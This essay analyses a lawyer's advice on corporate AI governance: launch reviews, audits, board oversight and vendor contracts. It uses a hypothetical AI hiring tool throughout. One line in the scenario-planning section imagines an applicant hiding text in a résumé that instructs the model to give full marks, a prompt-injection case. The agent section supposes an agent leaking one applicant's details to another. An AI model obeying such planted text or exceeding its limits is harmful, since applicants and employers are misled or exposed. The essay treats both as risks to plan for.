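Under this advice, a policy for the hiring tool might forbid customers from using it to reject applicants automatically. A named product manager would be responsible for the error rates. The team would stop for a legal check before choosing training data, before testing the tool on real applicants and before switching to a new version of the supplier's model.

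The article also recommends scenario planning, in which the team simulates real uses and looks for unintended consequences. The lawyer might ask what happens if an employer uses a tool tested on sales staff to hire nurses, or if an applicant hides text in a résumé telling the model to award full marks. Human resources staff can help because they know how recruiters behave when they have 300 applications to review in an afternoon. IT staff can keep the logs needed for monitoring. Training also matters legally because a recruiter who cannot interpret the score does not count as human involvement under California's rules.

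In *5 First Steps Toward Responsible AI Oversight*, an undated piece for ACC Docket, Mack describes Maureen, the general counsel of a software company, who runs exercises in which a "red team" tries to exploit the company's AI systems and raises legal concerns while a "blue team" defends them. Mack doesn't give Maureen's surname, the company's name or any results, so the example shows that a legal department can run such an exercise but not that it prevents harm. Mack also tells lawyers to keep an inventory of every AI tool the company uses and to consider an independent auditor in addition to internal audits. The inventory is probably the most useful step for a small legal team, because the team can't oversee tools it doesn't know about.

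Neither article says how often to audit or what result should trigger a correction. "Regular" could mean every month or every three years, and Colorado's new law no longer requires an annual assessment. The hiring company would have to set its own rule. For example, it could audit the tool every six months and after each change of model, and suspend it if the gap in recall between groups exceeds the limit chosen before launch.

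### When software changes overnight

Pike, the Anthropic lawyer, says in the Stanford Law School interview that product teams no longer follow a launch process of six to eight weeks. AI agents can work on new features overnight, and people with no technical background can release software. A single launch review therefore seems outdated, and legal guidance has to be available to builders and their agents while they work. Anthropic's lawyers give product teams frameworks and prompts to build with. They also use agents to read code for signs of new features, sometimes before anyone has written a product brief.

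Pike keeps much of the launch review, including human judgment "at each gate" and the final legal review, but builders can answer some of Mack's questions as they work. Standing guidance can specify which datasets they may use and where to store applications, and an agent can alert the lawyer when a feature is about to launch in a new country.

Fairness testing is harder to speed up. An agent might rewrite the hiring tool's scoring method overnight, but the team still needs enough applicants with known qualifications to test it. The company could let builders change the screen layout freely but block any change to the scoring until they have run the fairness test. Colorado's law also slows updates a little, because developers must notify employers of material ones.

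Pike's account comes from one AI company, and Pike created Claude for Legal, which depends on lawyers trusting AI with their work. Many companies release more slowly, and Mack's checklist works for them much as she wrote it. For companies that release constantly, the seven questions are more useful as conditions for particular changes than as the agenda of one meeting.

### Who decides when lawyers and product leaders disagree

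Mack's checklist, like the Docket article, has no rule for settling a dispute. For example, the lawyer might want to delay the hiring tool because it misses too many qualified people in one group, while the head of product has promised customers a January release. Mack writes that "the smartest move may be to pause" if a team cannot answer all seven questions, but she does not say who can order the pause.

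In Mack's defence, a veto could make matters worse by giving product teams a reason to keep problems from their lawyers. The clearest cases are also covered by the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct. If a company's lawyer knows that a colleague is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury, the lawyer must generally refer the matter to higher authority, if necessary the board. But most launch disputes are about uncertain risks, which this rule doesn't cover.

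A company can settle those in advance. The head of product could decide unless the lawyer objects in writing. The launch would then wait, and a named executive who does not run the product would decide within a week. Mack already wants designated decision-makers for a crisis, so naming one for the launch would be a small addition.

This works only if senior people understand the dispute, and a recent survey suggests that many do not. Ciccarelli (2026), in *GC Risk Index 2026*, reports the answers of just over 200 general counsel and other senior legal leaders to a survey by Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They gave their boards an average of 2.9 out of 5 for readiness to oversee AI, and only 26% gave a 4 or 5. The legal teams had their own gaps:

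| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI adoption is outpacing governance | 59% |
| No formal approach to AI governance, or still developing early policy | 41% |
| Continuously review and update their processes | 21% |
| Legal reviews vendor terms, data use, privacy and similar issues before AI tools are deployed | 67% |
| Legal regularly briefs the board or senior leadership on AI risk | 23% |
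| AI governance sits with IT, security or a data team, with legal advising | 47% |
| Have protocols for disclosing a cyber incident but have not stress-tested them | 54% |

LawFuel's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Corporate Governance* (2026) reports that the respondents were mostly North American. Diligent's parent company sells governance software, so it benefits from findings that governance is weak. The board scores are lawyers' opinions of directors, not a test of what directors know. The last figure concerns cyber incidents, but a company that has not rehearsed its response to a data breach has probably not rehearsed one for a faulty hiring tool either.

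The survey supports Mack's concern that lawyers often get involved late, since far more of them review tools before use than brief the people who set strategy. It also shows that her advice is incomplete, because a product lawyer who takes the hiring dispute to the board may be raising AI risk there for the first time, a few weeks before a January release. Regular briefings would let directors learn about AI risk before they have to decide.

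## Contracts as a means of governing AI

In her June 2026 column for Above the Law, Mack argues that the AI decisions that matter most are made in a company's contracts with other firms, rather than in internal processes such as launch reviews, audits and board briefings. Policies describe what people should do with AI, while contracts settle who may train a model on whose data, who answers for the output, what evidence a vendor must provide about the system's behaviour, and when the customer may suspend the service or leave. She thinks contracts took on this role because AI spread faster than regulators, insurers and companies' own procedures could adapt.

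The hiring-tool company, for example, rents its language model from a supplier. Its privacy policy may promise applicants that it will use their data only to assess them. But if its contract lets the supplier use customer data "to improve services", the supplier may train on the applications, which would break the company's promise.

The law firm Tucker Ellis reasons similarly in a client alert, *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026). It says that most companies buy AI rather than build it, so much of their risk now comes from the vendor relationship.

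### Training rights

Training rights are the contract terms that determine whether a vendor may use a customer's data to train or improve a model. Mack considers them the most important and most misunderstood part of an AI contract. Many agreements, she writes, treat "use", "train" and "fine-tune" (train an existing model further on a smaller dataset) as a single permission. She tells lawyers to define input, training and output separately and to attach an explicit permission to each.

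The hiring tool's inputs are the job applications, and its outputs are the scores. Training is any use of either that changes a model. Suppose the contract allows the supplier to "use customer data to improve services". A lawyer following Mack's advice could replace that phrase with the invented wording below.

| Purpose | Replacement wording | Effect on a job application |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the service | Supplier may process inputs only to return outputs to Customer, and shall delete both within 30 days. | The model scores the application and does not change. |
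| Improving the customer's own model | Supplier may train a separate model for Customer, on data Customer approves in writing, and shall delete that model when this agreement ends. | The application may affect how the company's tool scores later applicants. |
| Improving a model shared with others | Supplier shall not use inputs, outputs or anything derived from them to train a model that serves anyone else, unless Customer signs a separate consent. | Without that consent, the application has no effect on competitors' products. |

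The shared model needs the strictest wording because deleting an application does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The company may also have no right to consent to this training if its contracts with customers or the applicants' privacy notices forbid it. If it does have the right, it can ask for a lower price in return for consenting.

Older contracts need checking too. Clauses that let a vendor "improve" or "enhance" its products can extend to AI training even if the parties signed them before generative AI existed, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026). In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission warned that a company that quietly changes its privacy terms to allow training may be acting unfairly or deceptively. The warning is little help to a customer whose original contract was already broad enough to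 allow training.

A contract's definitions can also leave gaps. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* counts inputs and outputs as customer data but excludes "Usage Data". A customer who negotiated a ban on training with "customer data" would still have to check what the AI company may do with usage data. The ban must also cover every company that handles the data. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, applies the no-training rule in its guidance to both the model's provider and any company whose application runs on the model.

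Mack adds that if a vendor cannot explain these distinctions, it may not have good control of its system. Company lawyers at two roundtables in July 2026 similarly reported that buyers too often found vendors unable to answer basic questions about their own products, which was often more worrying than the contract terms, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026). However, a salesperson may not know the answer, so the lawyer should ask an engineer before drawing conclusions.

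### From promises to verifiable controls

Even a clear ban on training is only the vendor's promise. Mack sees customers moving towards verifiable controls, such as logs and audits, to check a vendor's promises about an AI system. She also favours rights that take effect when the system does something specific.

To check that the supplier is following the ban, the hiring company could require a list of the datasets used to train each new model version and have an independent auditor compare it with the supplier's logs. It could also send the supplier a few invented applications with distinctive details and later try to get new versions to reproduce those details. If one did, the supplier would almost certainly have trained on the applications, but a failure to reproduce them would show little, because models do not repeat most of what they learn from.

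In a November 2025 column, reposted as Xira's *Locking In Trust* (2025), Mack recommends contracts that require notice of significant changes to the model and give the customer a right to approve them and a right to end the contract. The hiring company, for example, could require 30 days' notice of a new version and rerun its fairness test on it. If recall differed between groups by more than 10 percentage points, the company could keep the old version or end the contract without penalty.

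Such a limit is easier to enforce than a warranty that the model is "fair", but in a small test the measured gap between groups could exceed it by chance. If a tool really found 60% of qualified applicants in both groups, the test would need nearly 200 qualified applicants from each group to keep the chance of a false alarm to one in 20.

Contracts seem to be moving slowly in this direction. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that vendors still often disclaim any warranty of accuracy, but that more deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor output. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from the Contracting Roundtable at Loeb’s AI Summit* describes an earlier discussion in which lawyers thought that credits against the customer's bill were often inadequate and that contracts could require vendors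 to retrain a faulty model. A credit to the hiring company would not help the applicants its tool had wrongly rejected.

### Agentic systems

An agentic system takes actions for a user without needing approval for each step. In a February 2026 column for Above the Law, Mack says the legally important feature of such systems is that they run continuously within limits that people set. Annual audits and promises made when a contract is signed are poorly suited to systems that work this way. The system changes gradually, so the parties may later disagree about when it changed and who should have noticed.

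Mack proposes that contracts specify what happens when an AI system crosses a defined threshold. In some 2025 agreements, she saw conditional permissions, notices and audits triggered by events, and ways for people to override the system. She calls these early signals and says none was standard. Yet in TermScout's *Contracts Are No Longer Static. They Are Trust Infrastructure*, she writes that contracts "crossed a threshold" that year. The cautious version is easier to believe because she doesn't say in either piece how many agreements contained such terms.

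Her March column, which Xira reposted as *AI Contracts Are Moving Faster Than The Laws. In-House Counsel Can’t Wait* (2026), reports an interview with John Pavolotsky, a technology lawyer at Stoel Rives. Pavolotsky says that AI is still software, but that "the entire risk model shifts" once it acts for people. His example is a future travel assistant that plans a hiking trip in the Bavarian Alps, then books and pays for the flights, lodging and guides. Mack goes further, concluding that clauses written for ordinary online software will "collapse" when AI tools make deals by themselves. She wants contracts to cover how far the system may act alone, which decisions people delegate to it, how it can fail and who is accountable.

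Suppose the hiring company adds an agent that writes to applicants and books interviews. Its contract with employers could deal with these points as follows:

- **Autonomy:** The agent may send invitations by itself, up to 50 a day.
- **Delegation:** It may draft rejections, but a recruiter must approve each one.
- **Failure:** If it reaches the daily limit or cannot read an application, it stops and alerts a named person.
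- **Accountability:** The hiring company pays for harm if the agent breaks these limits, and the employer pays if it gave the agent the wrong instructions.

This division of liability is based on who controls what. Vendors tend to prefer that approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025). Customers may push the vendor to guarantee that the agent complies with the law. Thresholds also catch only what the parties thought to measure. For example, a limit on invitations would not stop an agent from sending one applicant's details to another.

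The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and can bind them. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American summary of agency law. DeMott argues that agentic AI is a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, not the legal agent of either. If courts agree, neither the hiring company nor the employer can blame the software as if it were a separate party, which makes the accountability clause more important.

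Before drafting any of this, a company needs the AI inventory that Mack also recommends for oversight. Pavolotsky advises lawyers to concentrate on their own company's uses of AI rather than follow every bill. Mack accordingly tells them to list the AI the company builds, buys and embeds in other firms' platforms, and to record the limits on its autonomy, where data goes and which decisions people delegate to it. The hiring company builds the scoring software, buys the underlying model and may embed the tool in employers' recruitment systems. Each of these involves a different contract, and the company should not promise employers protections that its supplier has not promised it.

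### What the contract data show

The main figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a March 2025 article for Stanford's CodeX centre that compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online software. Mack took over TermScout, which supplied the data, weeks after publishing the article.

| Contract term | AI contracts | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
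| Vendor claims data rights beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Vendor warrants that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor covers intellectual property claims by third parties | 33% | Not given |

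Mack says TermScout gave her access to anonymised data from thousands of IT agreements, but she describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling". She does not say how many there were, how she or TermScout chose them, or whether customers had negotiated them.

The percentages suggest a small sample. The smallest sample that could produce every AI figure in the table is 24 contracts. A larger sample could too, but five different percentages picked at random would fit a sample of 24 or fewer less than one time in 100. If there were 24 contracts, chosen at random, the gaps in data rights and documentation warranties would be unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in legal compliance would be borderline, and the differences in liability caps could easily be due to chance.

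The figures are also getting old, although PYMNTS repeated the 92% in June 2026 without mentioning its age. TermScout's *Contract Signals Report* has more recent data on the confidentiality agreements that companies sign before a deal. In the first quarter of 2026, 38% of the agreements TermScout reviewed for large companies contained an AI provision, and 27% of those in the technology sector had "no model training" language. TermScout also gives no sample size for these. The agreements came through its own contract review platform, so they may overrepresent companies that are especially careful about contracts.

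### Contracts as product documentation

In her August 2026 column *AI Contracts Are Quietly Becoming The Best Product Documentation*, Mack argues that contracts now describe to customers how AI products work, as well as what the parties owe each other. Customers used to learn about software from manuals and demonstrations, while the contract covered matters such as payment and liability. She bases the claim on her own experience.

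A well-drafted contract can be more useful than a manual. A customer who reads the hiring company's terms might learn which model the tool uses, how long the company keeps applications and when a person must step in. A description in the contract is usually easier to enforce than something a salesperson said, because many contracts exclude earlier statements.

But the contract data give reason for caution, since few AI vendors in the sample promised even that their product would match its manual. Contracts also go out of date when the software changes. Vendors often deal with this by linking to a web page, which leaves the customer depending on a description that the vendor can rewrite. The contract should require notice of changes to that page and preserve the earlier versions.

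### Whether clearer contracts close faster

In her June column, Mack claims that detailed contracts speed up deals because vague terms invite argument, while clear ones give everyone something concrete to assess. Her reasoning is plausible, but she offers no figures.

TermScout's research does not settle whether clearer contracts close faster. The company says that *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* analyses thousands of real agreements. Mack writes in her summary of the report that the data show clearer contracts do close faster, and her colleague Spencer Lasley writes in TermScout's *The Inflection Point Before 2026* (2026) that they tend to shorten negotiations. Neither gives a closing time or a comparison group. The text of an agreement cannot show how long it took to negotiate, so TermScout would also need the dates when talks began and ended. It would then have to rule out other explanations,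 such as simpler deals or better-organised sellers.

In TermScout's *Why Trust Needs Proof as Contracts Scale in 2026* (2026), Mack says that certified agreements accelerate sales. She has a financial interest in TermScout's certificates, which is directly relevant to this claim.

Some evidence counts against the claim that better contracts speed up deals. Loeb & Loeb's account of its earlier roundtable calls contracting a "chokepoint" for some organisations, and Morgan Lewis says accuracy thresholds take a lot of time to create. Mack herself, in a column that Xira reposted as *From Boilerplate To Architecture* (2026), admits that matching legal terms to the technology is "slower than boilerplate". The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, in a post that closely matches her June argument, says only that better contracts "can" speed up deals in many cases.

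These views are compatible if clear terms take longer to write but less time to agree on. A seller that writes one good contract and sends it to 500 customers may save time overall, while a buyer that negotiates a special contract for one purchase may not. A seller could test this by randomly assigning similar customers its old or new contract and recording how many days each customer takes to sign.

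### Small customers, outsiders and unused rights

Many customers cannot negotiate their AI contracts. A vendor is unlikely, for example, to let a customer paying $200 a month approve its model updates. Vendors often offer better liability terms only on more expensive plans, according to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, warns that a startup can come to depend on an AI provider and then have little protection when the provider changes its prices, model or terms. Sample clauses exist, but the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) runs to 59 pages and is meant for in-house intellectual property lawyers, whom most startups don't have.

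Mack's advice to read the contract still helps such a customer, who can choose another vendor, withhold sensitive data or keep what Walter calls a "plan B". But the vendor has made most of the governance decisions, and the customer can only accept them or leave.

People harmed by a system have even less influence because they are usually not parties to the contract. A rejected applicant has signed neither the employer's contract with the hiring company nor the hiring company's contract with its supplier. The applicant generally cannot enforce either contract and may never see the logs. The companies may also have little reason to pay for fairness tests if errors mostly harm applicants. Contracts can help employers meet their duties to applicants under Colorado's new law, but those duties apply regardless of the contracts' terms.

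Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, makes a related argument about governments, without discussing Mack. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department blacklisted it. Alais objects that a government and a company were settling a human rights question between themselves, and that the people affected had no formal way to contest the terms. Applicants have no formal way to contest the terms of a hiring contract either, though the stakes there are far lower.

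The third weakness is that audit rights do nothing if nobody uses them. Mushahwar and Wagner, in *AI Governance Is Not Policy It Is Infrastructure*, argue that governance that exists only in documents cannot scale, and that companies need monitoring systems that produce evidence. They are criticising policies, but the criticism also applies to contracts, which are documents too. If the hiring company has a right to inspect the supplier's logs but no one to read them, it is hardly better off than with a bare promise. The company should name the person who will use each right and have the supplier send the most important records automatically.

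### Whether companies still need committees

Near the end of the June column, Mack writes, "None of this requires a new framework or a new committee." This seems to contradict her other advice. In a 2024 ACC Docket article, Mack, Go and Nisewaner call for "robust governance structures", and in her ACC Docket piece on first steps, Mack recommends a supervisory framework with input from every business unit that uses AI. Three months before the June column, she told lawyers to "build targeted frameworks" for contracts and revisit them every quarter.

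Another column, Above the Law's *AI Governance Starts With Contract Governance, Says Christine Uri*, helps reconcile the two positions. Uri, a former chief legal officer whom Mack interviewed, tells companies to set up or join an AI oversight council, write internal policies, audit existing contracts and train staff. Mack endorses the list and emphasizes the contract audit. Goldberg and Folks (2026), in *AI Governance*, likewise treat vendor contracts as one part of a wider system of policies, processes and controls.

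The June sentence is consistent with this if "none of this" refers to the task Mack sets next, to pick one vendor agreement and read it for the decisions it contains. A lawyer can do that tomorrow without forming a committee. But to act on the result, someone with authority has to decide whether to give up training rights for a discount, or whether to suspend a supplier after a failed fairness test. A company needs a new body only if it has nobody to make those decisions.

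Mack's broader claim, that AI governance has moved into contracts, is harder to defend. A company that builds its own model has no vendor contract to govern its testing of that model. Uri also warns that employees who have heard nothing from their employer about AI are already pasting confidential information into ChatGPT. Better terms with approved vendors will not stop them, but a clear policy and some training might.
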